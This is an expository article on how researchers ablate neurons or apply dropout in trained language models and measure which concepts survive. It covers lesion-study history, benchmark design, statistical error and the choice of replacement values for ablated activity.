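# Which concepts survive neuron ablation and dropout in trained language models

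## Neurons, ablation, dropout and what it means for a concept to survive

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts its weights, which can number in the billions, until the predictions are good. Nobody decides which weights will handle grammar, arithmetic or the word "hammer", so researchers have to find out afterwards. One of the oldest methods is to switch off part of the trained network, give it the same questions as before and compare the answers. Neuropsychologists reason in much the same way about patients with brain injuries, and some of the earliest networks to be deliberately damaged were models of such patients.

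The part researchers switch off is usually a set of neurons. Sometimes they choose the neurons deliberately and sometimes at random, as in a training technique called dropout. Some words and abilities disappear after light damage, while others survive heavy damage.

### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Inside each block, an attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun it refers to. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. Both layers add their results to the token's vector, which then passes to the next block.

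With x for the incoming vector, the feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b)

The matrix W_in stretches x into a longer vector, often four times as long, and b is a list of offsets. The function σ acts on each number by itself; ReLU, the plainest choice, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. W_out then brings the result back to the original length. (Some models add another offset at the end.) The neurons are the numbers in the middle, just after σ. If hᵢ is the value of neuron i and wᵢ is the matching column of W_out, the whole layer is a sum:

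FF(x) = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

So each neuron adds a fixed direction to the running vector, scaled by the neuron's value on the given token. Removing a neuron removes its term from the sum. Many newer models, including Llama, multiply σ's output elementwise by a second linear projection of x before applying W_out. In those models, a neuron is one entry of that product.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, ablated neurons in several open models to remove particular skills. They targeted the middle of the feed-forward layer because earlier work had located stored associations there, and because in BERT, an older Google model, more than 80% of inputs activate fewer than 10% of these neurons, which suggests that the neurons are specialised. They did not ablate the residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer, because they suspected that tasks do not align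 with its individual dimensions.

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi define a neuron more broadly in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, as any single output dimension of any component. By this definition, a layer block of the BERT base model has 768 neurons and one attention head has 64. Removing "five per cent of the neurons" can therefore mean quite different amounts of damage in two papers.

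### Ablation and dropout

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activity with another value while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The simplest replacement is zero, but an average value or the neuron's value on another input also works, and the choice can change the result. Pochinkov and Schoots ablate a neuron by editing the weights. They set its row of W_in, its offset and its column of W_out to zero, which removes the term hᵢwᵢ for every later input.

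Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, switched off a fresh random set of units for each training example, so that no unit could rely on particular partners being present. In the form that most software now uses, the procedure draws a mask rᵢ for each unit, equal to 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and replaces hᵢ with

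rᵢhᵢ / (1 − p)

The division makes up for the dropped units. Each unit is kept with probability 1 − p, so its average value over many masks is (1 − p) · hᵢ / (1 − p), which equals hᵢ. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the values of the kept units increase by about 11%, and at 0.5 they double.

The original paper differs in two ways that can confuse readers. Srivastava and colleagues shrank the weights after training instead of scaling up the surviving units during it, which gives the next layer the same average input. They also used p for the probability of *keeping* a unit. At 0.5 the keep-probability and the dropout rate are equal, but someone who mistakes a keep-probability of 0.9 for a dropout rate overstates the share of units dropped ninefold.

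Researchers normally turn dropout off after training, so the whole network runs. They can turn it back on in the finished model, and this inference-time dropout is easy to confuse with dropout during training and with ablation.

| | Which units go | For how long | Rescaling | Do the weights adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dropout | A random set | One training step | Yes, by 1/(1 − p) | Yes |
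| Inference-time dropout | A random set | One pass through the model | Usually, by 1/(1 − p) | No |
| Permanent removal of chosen units | The researcher's choice | The whole test | None | No |

Ablation and dropout affect a layer differently even at the same rate. Permanently setting a random 10% of a layer's neurons to zero reduces the layer's output to 90% of its original value, averaged over possible choices of neurons. Inference-time dropout at a rate of 0.1 keeps the average output the same but adds noise. At a dropout rate of p, a neuron with normal value hᵢ has a standard deviation of |hᵢ| · √(p/(1 − p)), which is a third of the value's normal size at a rate of 0.1 and equal to it at 0.5. The noise also changes with each pass, so a neuron that is missing for one word may be back for the next. A researcher who draws a single random mask and keeps it for the whole test is doing random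 ablation, even if the function in the code is named dropout.

The models that Pochinkov and Schoots tested also differ in their training. Meta trained OPT and Galactica with a dropout rate of 0.1, while the research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models without dropout. Applying dropout at inference therefore adds a kind of noise that OPT's weights were trained with but Pythia's were not.

### One unit or a hundred

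Whether a concept survives ablation depends partly on how many units represent it. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local representations, in which each thing has one unit of its own, from distributed representations, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many things. Researchers still use this distinction.

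Suppose a toy network can signal "hammer" in two ways: a local version sets one unit to 1, and a spread-out version sets a hundred units to 0.01 each. A later layer adds up the relevant units and registers a hammer if the total is above 0.5. If a random tenth of all the units in the network are removed, the local version is unaffected nine times in ten and loses the signal completely the other time. In the spread-out version, the total falls to roughly 0.9 every time, well above the threshold, and the signal fails only when about half of the hundred units are removed. The average signal left is the same in both versions, but spreading it across many units makes the loss gradual instead of all at once.

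The spread-out hammer is robust because all hundred units carry the same information, so any sixty of them are enough. This is redundancy, which means that the same information is available from more than one set of units, and it has little to do with being spread out. A distributed representation can have very little redundancy. Hinton and colleagues describe a network in which the pattern for "chimpanzee" has one part that all apes share and another part that sets chimpanzees apart. If that second part is small, losing a handful of units can reduce the pattern to that of a generic ape, even though most of it is intact.

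A distributed code is also compatible with localisation on a larger scale. Hinton and colleagues expected different modules to represent very different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In a lesion study, researchers might find that one region matters for sentence structure but find no single unit in it for any particular structure.

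Many feed-forward neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models, and proposes superposition as the reason. In superposition, a network can store more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog") than it has units by letting the directions that represent them overlap.

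Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which one unit holds two features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the unit computes h = f₁ − f₂. The next layer reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. This fails only when both features occur together and cancel out. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both occur together in one input in 10,000. Ablating the unit removes both features, however unrelated they are.

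Shi and colleagues and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, both point out that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. If two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. Yet the two feature directions are still at right angles, and there are no more features than neurons. If only the first feature is active and one neuron is set to zero, half of that feature's signal remains, and a false signal of the same strength appears for the second feature, positive or negative depending on the neuron. Ablation can therefore add false content as well as remove real content, so a damaged model may give a confident wrong answer instead of no answer.

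### Reading networks with lesions

The early experimenters were looking for wrong answers. Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder that follows brain damage, in which a patient may see the word RIVER and say "ocean". Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a network to turn letter strings into meanings, then damaged it to see whether it would make the same kind of mistake.

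*Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes Hinton and Shallice's design in detail. The network learned 40 short words in five categories: animals, foods, body parts, and indoor and outdoor objects. Letters fed into 40 intermediate units, which fed into 68 units that each stood for a hand-written piece of meaning, such as "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a roughly correct pattern towards an exact one. Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and repeated each kind of lesion ten times. They counted a response only if the output was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other word's.

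The damaged network made errors of meaning (reading CAT as "dog"), errors of spelling ("cot") and mixtures of the two ("rat"). Lesions almost anywhere in the network produced all three more often than chance. Hinton and Shallice wanted this result because patients with deep dyslexia also tend to make all three kinds of error together.

Which concept survives a lesion can depend on the training run, a less welcome result but a more useful one for anyone lesioning a language model now. When Hinton and Shallice cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of the food words correctly, compared with 34% for the next best category. The difference was statistically significant and looked like evidence of a special store for food. But it appeared at no other lesion site, and it was absent when they made the same cut in a second network trained from different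 random starting weights. Most large language models are trained only once, so this check is hard to repeat on them.

### Double dissociation

Plaut and Shallice then trained a network on 20 concrete words and 20 abstract ones, in pairs such as TART and TACT that differ by one letter. Concrete words had an average of 18.2 semantic features, and abstract words had 4.7. Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units left 53% of concrete words and 25% of abstract ones correct. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units reversed the order, leaving 28% of concrete words and 43% of abstract ones correct.

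This is a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage harms A and spares B, and another harms B and spares A, although here both lesions hurt both kinds of word. Neuropsychologists have traditionally taken a double dissociation between two patients as evidence of separate modules for the two tasks. The network had no module for abstract words. All 40 words went through the same units, but the concrete words, with their richer meanings, got more help from the clean-up units, and the abstract words relied more on the direct route from the letters.

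McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced a starker case with a small network that learned English past tenses. When they deleted 80% of its connections before training, it scored 75% on regular verbs and 22% on exceptions. When they instead hid the regular ending in 60% of cases during training, it scored 38% on regular verbs and 97% on exceptions. Both impairments affected what the network learned, so the result applies only by analogy to a model damaged after training.

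Researchers have disputed how far a single distributed system can do this. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria defends a conclusion he and Chater reached in 1995, that networks without modules show only one-way dissociations, in which regular items outlast irregular ones. The conclusion sets aside effects of small scale, as in some early demonstrations where the networks were so small that individual neurons acted as modules. It also holds only if the experimenter controls for how often each item occurs in training. Where common irregular items compete with rare regular ones, Bullinaria finds that damage spread over a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation without modules. He regards his disagreement with Plaut's later work on concrete and abstract words as mostly one of terminology. That seems fair, because Plaut and Shallice damaged two different pathways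 that could be called modules of a sort, though they were not separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

Bullinaria also describes a mistake that is easy to make with language models. Suppose performance on task A declines steadily with damage, while performance on task B holds up at first and then collapses, so that the two curves cross. A light lesion makes A look more fragile and a heavy one makes B look more fragile, even though both tasks use the same units. Comparing the tasks at several levels of damage reveals the crossover. Chance can also produce this pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues from a network with a single mechanism that, given enough random lesions, the two tails of a bell curve will include a few that happen to badly impair A and a few that happen to badly impair B.

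### What "survived" refers to

Language models are much larger than the reading networks. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT has about half a million feed-forward neurons. Hinton and Shallice had also written down what each of their 68 meaning units stood for, so after a lesion they could look at the damaged meaning directly. A language model has no such list. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and tracked the damage by checking how often the model still predicted the next token correctly in computer code and in general text.

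Saying that a concept survived always means that a behaviour on some test survived. Even in the reading network, where the meanings could be inspected, whether a concept survived depended on the test. Removing every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units cut correct reading to 40%, and the other 60% of trials gave no acceptable response. Yet in 91.7% of the trials without a response, the damaged pattern was still closest to the right category, against 20% by chance, and in 87.5% it was closer to the right word than to any other word in that category, against 12.5% by chance. Two networks with similar reading scores can also retain very different amounts of information. A lesion nearer the letters brought correct reading down to 35%, but the corresponding figures were 48.3% and 49.0%.

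A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses this gap between performance, the score, and competence, the underlying ability. One of its examples is a set of false-belief puzzles, which psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children, but did much worse when another researcher changed the puzzles slightly. If a model can pass the original puzzles by matching familiar wording, it may still pass them that way after an ablation, and a researcher could learn little from the unchanged score about whether the model had any grasp of false belief to begin with.

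Millière and Buckner add that a model can fail a test and still have the ability being tested. A damaged model that fails a multiple-choice arithmetic test may have lost the ability to do arithmetic, or it may just have stopped answering with a letter.

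## Defining a category and measuring its loss

To test whether a model's knowledge of tools survives neuron removal better than its knowledge of animals, a researcher needs a set of questions for each category, a way to score the answers and a way to compare the two losses. A poor choice of any of these can make one category look more robust when the damage affected both equally.

### From a concept to a set of items

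Many tests use minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the feature being tested. BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, has 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, each with one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one ("these cats" against "these cat"). *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) explains that a model passes a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The model therefore doesn't need to be trained to answer questions first, and guessing gets half the pairs right.

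*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) applies the same idea to concepts such as helping and hindering, or left and right. The model has to match a short text with the context that makes it plausible. The benchmark has 4,374 items in 11 domains. The scores of 20 open-weight models varied widely across domains, so a difference between two domains after neuron ablation may reflect how hard each test is.

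Test items can also contain clues that have nothing to do with the concept. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), researchers checked for this by training models on different kinds of English, such as speech addressed to children, and making verb-meaning pairs from each kind. Models scored well only on pairs from the kind of English they had learned from, so quirks in how the pairs were made could not explain the high scores. In an ablation study, the equivalent check is to give the items to a model that should not have the concept, or to delete the question and see whether the intact model still picks the right answer.

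HellaSwag, a popular test of common sense, does badly on the second check. Each item describes an everyday scene and offers four continuations, one real and three written by an early GPT model. When Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, deleted the scene or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The wrong continuations contained typos or bad grammar in 68.6% of questions, compared with 24.1% for the right ones. Llama 3.2 1B also scored higher when the right answer was the longest (0.72) than when it was not (0.59). A damaged model could therefore lose whatever grasp of everyday events it had and still score fairly well by picking the longest grammatical option.

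### Matching the categories

Two categories should differ in content and in as little else as possible. Word frequency is an obvious problem, because "dog" appears far more often than "awl" in a model's training text. Familiarity has a similar effect in people with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of meanings, who name familiar things much more reliably than unfamiliar ones. But *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* also describes patients with semantic aphasia, who have trouble controlling their use of that knowledge and named about 33% of items correctly whether or not the items were familiar. Because the effect of frequency depends on the kind of damage, researchers can't correct for it afterwards with a standard adjustment and have to match the items for frequency beforehand.

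*FreqBLiMP* (2026) rebuilds every BLiMP set in three word-frequency bands, with 1,000 pairs per set in each band. It swaps the nouns, verbs and adjectives but keeps the grammar the same. It measures frequency on the Zipf scale, where one point is a factor of ten and a score of 3 means about one occurrence per million words. It scores the exact form in the sentence, so "walked" and "walk" have separate scores. A researcher can use the same scale to pair each tool word with an animal word of similar frequency, and should also match sentence length.

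Difficulty is harder to match, because a model can have the same accuracy on two categories but be much less confident in its correct answers on one of them. Suppose the intact model answers every two-choice question in two categories correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.99 in the first category and 0.60 in the second. If damage lowers the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1 in both, the first probability falls to 0.97 and the second to 0.36. Accuracy then stays at 100% in the first category and drops to zero in the second. This is a ceiling effect, since both categories started at the maximum accuracy and their scores could not show that the second was much closer to failing.

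### The retained fraction

Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare across tests with different chance levels. The retained fraction corrects for this:

R = (a_damaged − c) / (a_intact − c)

Here a is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70 on a two-choice test, R is 0.20/0.40, or 50%. The same fall on a four-choice test gives 0.45/0.65, or 69%.

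The usual value for c is one divided by the number of options, which is too low if the options themselves contain clues to the answer. In Chizhov and colleagues' data, Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing the most likely continuation, scored about 0.84 on HellaSwag with the scene and 0.62 without it. Suppose an ablation lowered the score with the scene to 0.62. With c at 0.25, the retained fraction would be 63%, which would suggest that common sense had mostly survived. With c at 0.62, the retained fraction would be zero. The second figure is the better measure, since the scene would no longer improve the score.

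The formula also becomes unreliable when the intact model scores close to chance, because it divides any error in the damaged score by a_intact − c. With 100 two-choice items, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is 0.05, so the retained fraction has an error of at least 0.17 if the intact model scored 0.80, and at least 0.5 if it scored 0.60. Below 0.60, the fraction is useless. If the intact model scored at chance, it has no measurable ability to lose, so a flat score under damage is a floor effect.

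### Memory and reasoning under dropout

Caiado and Hahsler (2026) reported in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* that heavy dropout destroys memory but leaves reasoning almost untouched. They fine-tuned (further trained) each of 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, with about 4 million to 355 million parameters, on 800 true-or-false items. They then tested each model on 200 more items, 100 for memory and 100 for reasoning, and repeated the test 100 times at each of five dropout settings.

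The "memory" items came from SQuAD, a reading test, and each gave a question, the first 200 characters of a Wikipedia passage and an answer, either the correct one or one taken from a different question. The "reasoning" items paired a HellaSwag scene with its real continuation or a wrong one. These labels overstate how well the items isolate memory and reasoning. A model can often reject an answer taken from another question because it is the wrong type, such as a date in reply to a "who" question, and the passage will sometimes contain the right answer. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats recall and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, since most tasks need both.

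The accuracies below are Caiado and Hahsler's averages over all 19 models. The retained fractions are calculated from these averages, using c = 0.5 and the accuracy with dropout off as the intact score.

| Dropout rate (attention / feed-forward) | Memory accuracy | Memory retained | Reasoning accuracy | Reasoning "retained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.804 | 100% | 0.508 | 100% |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.792 | 96% | 0.492 | −100% |
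| 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.588 | 29% | 0.479 | −263% |
| 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.538 | 13% | 0.494 | −75% |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.533 | 11% | 0.497 | −38% |

Caiado and Hahsler concluded that memory depends on precise activity in particular circuits, while reasoning uses "distributed, redundant representations" that keep working when dropout hits most of the network. (Their conclusion gives much smaller average losses than the table, 8.7 points for memory and 2.3 for reasoning, and does not explain the difference.)

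The reasoning scores cannot support this. Chance is 0.5, and the models averaged 0.508 with dropout off. If dropout had eliminated their reasoning ability, the average would have fallen by only 0.008, which is less than one item in 100. The standard error for one model on 100 items is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 0.05, so a model guessing at random would score between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time. Averaging over 19 models removes only some of that noise because all 19 answered the same 100 items. The implausible percentages in the last column come from dividing by 0.008.

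Even the 11% for memory may be too high. Caiado and Hahsler balanced true and false answers within the full 500 items for each task, but the split they describe preserved only the ratio between the two tasks. A random 100 of those 500 items could easily contain 45 or 55 true answers. A badly damaged model that always answered "true" would then score 0.45 or 0.55, and 0.533 is within that range.

One model, DeBERTa-v3-small, could do the reasoning task. It scored 0.669 at a dropout rate of 0.1, more than three standard errors above chance. Its score at a rate of 0.6 would have tested the claim, but the paper does not report it.

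The larger DeBERTa-v3-base provides some indirect evidence of the opposite pattern. With dropout off, it averaged 0.800 over the two tasks. Memory accuracy cannot exceed 1, so reasoning accuracy must have been at least 0.600. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the model scored 0.938 on memory and 0.462 on reasoning, so reasoning fell by at least 0.138 and memory by at most 0.062. Dropout therefore appears to have hurt reasoning more than memory in the only model whose published figures allow the comparison. This evidence is weak, however, because the lower bound on the fall in reasoning is only about twice its standard error.

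### Checking the dropout switch

Two results in the same paper suggest that the dropout settings did not always work as Caiado and Hahsler intended. With dropout off, a model should give identical answers every time, but ALBERT's accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0129. GPT-Neo's accuracy did not vary at all with dropout supposedly on, which Caiado and Hahsler took as a sign of stability.

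The software probably explains both. Caiado and Hahsler used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which stores dropout rates under different names for different models. Hugging Face's *ALBERT* page lists a separate rate for the final classifier, with a default of 0.1. Setting the attention and feed-forward rates to zero would leave the classifier's dropout on. Hugging Face's *GPT Neo* page lists three rates that all default to zero, and their names differ from the ones GPT-2 uses. Code that wrote the new rates under GPT-2's names would leave GPT-Neo with no dropout, and GPT-Neo's memory scores would raise the average for "damaged" models.

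ALBERT's general dropout rate also applies to the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first block) and to a layer that summarises the text for the classifier, so using it to raise "feed-forward" dropout damages those parts too.

A researcher can easily catch these faults by listing every dropout module in the loaded model with its rate, then running one input twice in each setting. The output probabilities should match exactly with dropout off and differ with it on. Checking the answers alone is not enough, because a model that outputs "true" for every input will also look perfectly stable.

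It is also unclear whether the dropout rate changed during fine-tuning. Caiado and Hahsler write that they evaluated each model at the five settings "after training", which suggests they fine-tuned one model per architecture. But they also write that they changed the rates before loading the "checkpoints", a word they use elsewhere for the public models they started from. If they fine-tuned a new copy at each setting, the copy at 0.6 had only 250 training steps under very heavy noise, so its poor memory score might mean that it never learned the task.

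The result for a RoBERTa model already trained on SQuAD fits that second reading. Its overall accuracy fell from 0.735 with dropout off to 0.497 at a rate of 0.1, which Caiado and Hahsler call a typical training rate. The standard deviation between runs was 0.031, close to the 0.035 expected from answering 200 items by coin toss. A failed fine-tuning run would explain this more easily than mild noise in a model that had learned the task. Anyone repeating the experiment should fine-tune once and load the same saved weights for every dropout setting.

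### How many items and how many masks

Running the same test 100 times produces a lot of data but does not add any items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

In this formula, n is the number of items, K is the number of runs, x is an item's average score over many runs, and σ² is the variance of its score from run to run. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. With 100 items and 100 runs, the standard error is 0.029. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent would give 0.005.

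Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. According to *GYROval* (2026), the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + ρ(K − 1), where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. In Miller's example ρ is 1/3, so the 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. *GYROval* also finds that even with 11 to 20 models as the sample, comparisons produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time when the nominal rate is 5%.

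Comparing the intact and damaged models item by item gives a much smaller standard error than comparing their total scores. Suppose that out of 100 items, the damaged model gets 12 wrong that the intact model got right, and 2 right that the intact model got wrong, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The standard error of the fall is 0.061 if the researcher treats the two scores as independent, but 0.036 if she takes the difference on each item first.

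The same choice affects how many items she needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.70, she needs about 290 items per category by the standard formula for two independent scores. Pairing reduces that to about 110 if the items change as in the example. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this kind of calculation and can account for items that are hard for both models. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters because in a study of 20 categories, one will probably appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

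The usual error bar, 1.96 standard errors either side, has zero width if the model gets 20 out of 20 right, so small categories need a different kind. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals of the usual type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1.

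The choice of mask, meaning the set of neurons removed, is a separate source of error. If a researcher removes a random 10% of neurons and keeps the same ones out for the whole test, the score depends on which neurons she removed. The variance of the average score over n items and M masks is roughly A/n + B/M + C/(nM), where A and B measure how much items and masks differ, and C covers the remaining variation. A large number of items therefore cannot make up for too few masks, or the reverse. It helps to test both categories under the same masks, so that an unusually destructive mask affects both.

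Each run in Caiado and Hahsler's experiment mixes 200 masks rather than using a single one, because ordinary dropout code draws a new mask for every item in a batch. The spread between runs therefore does not show how much depends on which units are missing. Some of the reported spreads are also inconsistent with each other. For DeBERTa-v3-small, the standard deviations are 0.0139 on memory, 0.0527 on reasoning and 0.0161 overall. The overall score is the average of the other two, so its standard deviation must be at least half the difference between theirs, which is 0.0194.

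### Accuracy, answer probability and free generation

Accuracy changes only when an answer flips from right to wrong. The probability of the right answer shows damage earlier, and using it also removes the randomness of sampling an answer, which cuts the variance by two-thirds in Miller's example.

Probabilities can still make a concept seem to survive, because most tests only compare the options with one another. Suppose an intact model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and three wrong ones 0.1 each. After an ablation, these fall to 0.006 and 0.001. The right option still has two-thirds of the probability shared among the four, but the model now has a 99% chance of writing something else. A researcher can detect this loss by recording the raw probabilities as well as the share.

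Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found the same problem when they removed whole layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when they compared the likelihoods of the options, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops when the models had to write out their answers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that removing certain single layers sharply reduces performance on written mathematics and code, while performance on classification benchmarks is fairly well preserved. Song and colleagues' comparison is more useful here because it changes the scoring and keeps the benchmark the same.

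Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They used a method that picks out less important weights to set half of Qwen3-8B's weights to zero, then asked the model the same questions in three formats. Across nine languages, it retained about 79% of its score when it had to write the answer, 90% when the prompt listed the right answer among four candidates, and 95% when the researchers compared the likelihoods of the four candidates. Multiple-choice tests alone would have understated the loss in written answers.

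When the damaged model could choose the right answer but not write it, the answer's first token still typically ranked third or fourth. Wen and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question and counted a success if any was right. That score fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%, while the score for the model's single most likely answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. Smaller Qwen3 models, however, lost at least as much on multiple choice as on writing. There is no fixed correction from one format to the other, so a researcher has to run both on the same items.

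The list of options can also supply the missing knowledge. Written answers were 75.8% accurate when the options included the right answer, 46.9% when there were no options, and 42.2% when all the options were wrong. Every prompt also included a passage about the topic, so even the hardest format tested reading more than recall. An ablation that destroyed stored facts but spared the ability to copy from the prompt might reduce accuracy only a little in any of the three formats.

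Free generation can instead make a concept look lost when it isn't. In an example from Wen and colleagues about when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the damaged one answered "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but true, yet the scoring rule counted it as wrong because it did not contain the expected words. The damaged model may also fail some questions because it no longer follows the expected format. When Wen and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the gap between the intact and damaged models in Swahili shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5.

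## Choosing what replaces a removed neuron's activity

Researchers often ablate a neuron by setting its activation to zero. But later layers process zero like any other activation, and zero is a very unusual value for some neurons.

### A neuron that normally sits at 3

Suppose a hypothetical neuron has a value h of 5 in the 10% of texts that mention a tool and 3 in the rest. Two units in the next layer depend on it. Unit A computes ReLU(h − 4), so it equals 1 when the text mentions a tool and 0 otherwise. Unit B computes ReLU(2 − h). Because h never fell below 3 in training, B was always 0, so training could not correct the effect B has on the rest of the network when it is active.

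If the researcher sets h to 0, A stays at 0 even when the text mentions a tool, so the model loses the information that the neuron carried. Setting h to 0 also raises B to 2 on every input, so the model may start failing questions about animals or arithmetic, which are unrelated to the neuron. If she sets h to 3 instead, the model loses the same information about tools, but B stays at 0 and the model processes ordinary text as before.

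In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of false information "spoofing". Spoofing can put later layers into a state that never occurred in training, as with unit B. It can also make the model treat the input as a different but ordinary one, which would happen here if h were 5 on a text about cats. Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and one component that distinguishes them. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead gets its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

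### Seven replacements

In this table, x is the current input, h(x) is the neuron's normal value on x, and D is a dataset of inputs. M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x, a) is its output with the neuron fixed at a, and the loss L measures the difference between these two outputs. The last column shows the value the invented neuron would receive on a text that mentions a tool.

| Replacement | Value | Tool example |
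|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | (1/\|D\|) Σ h(x′), summed over every x′ in D | 3.2 |
| Resampled | h(x′) for one random x′ from D | 3 nine times in ten, otherwise 5 |
| Counterfactual | h(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched input with a different right answer | 3 if the match has no tool, 5 if it has another tool |
| Optimal | The constant a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over D | Typically between 4 and 5, a weak hint of a tool |
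| Peak | y + ε/2, where the histogram bin from y to y + ε holds the most values | About 3 |
| Noise | h(x) + z, with z drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 | Scattered around 5 |

Adding noise to a neuron's activity leaves much of the information in place. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would make unit A wrongly active on about 16% of ordinary texts and wrongly inactive on about 16% of texts about tools, but its activity would still be correct most of the time. Adding noise therefore tests how precise a neuron's value has to be, but it is a poor test of whether the model can do without the neuron.

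The mean depends heavily on the dataset. The 3.2 in the table comes from mixed text. If the researcher averages over her tool questions alone, the mean is 5, so the "removed" neuron keeps its normal value during the tool test and knowledge of tools appears to survive. An optimal constant fitted only to tool questions has the same problem. She can still use these category-specific values to test whether the model needs the neuron to tell one tool from another, but she needs a dataset that also covers other things to test whether the model needs it to recognise tools at all.

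*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In one of its tests, mean-ablating either a set of heads linked to reasoning or a set from the base model lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so a researcher using only mean ablation would have seen little difference between the two sets.

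Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position. Only the longest prompts in a dataset reach the last few positions, where a mean could nearly match one prompt's own activity, so they pool the later positions. They also don't replace activity at the padding token that starts each prompt, since it is the same for every input and so carries no information about any of them.

### How much of the damage is spoofing

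Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to reduce spoofing as far as possible. Zero, mean, resampled and optimal replacements all remove all information from the component about the current input. Among such methods, optimal ablation always gives the lowest loss on the data used to fit it, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, and that average can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, which optimal ablation uses. Any loss above the optimal figure must therefore come from spoofing.

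They measured this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers in turn. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So even under mean ablation, most of the loss attributed to a typical component came from spoofing.

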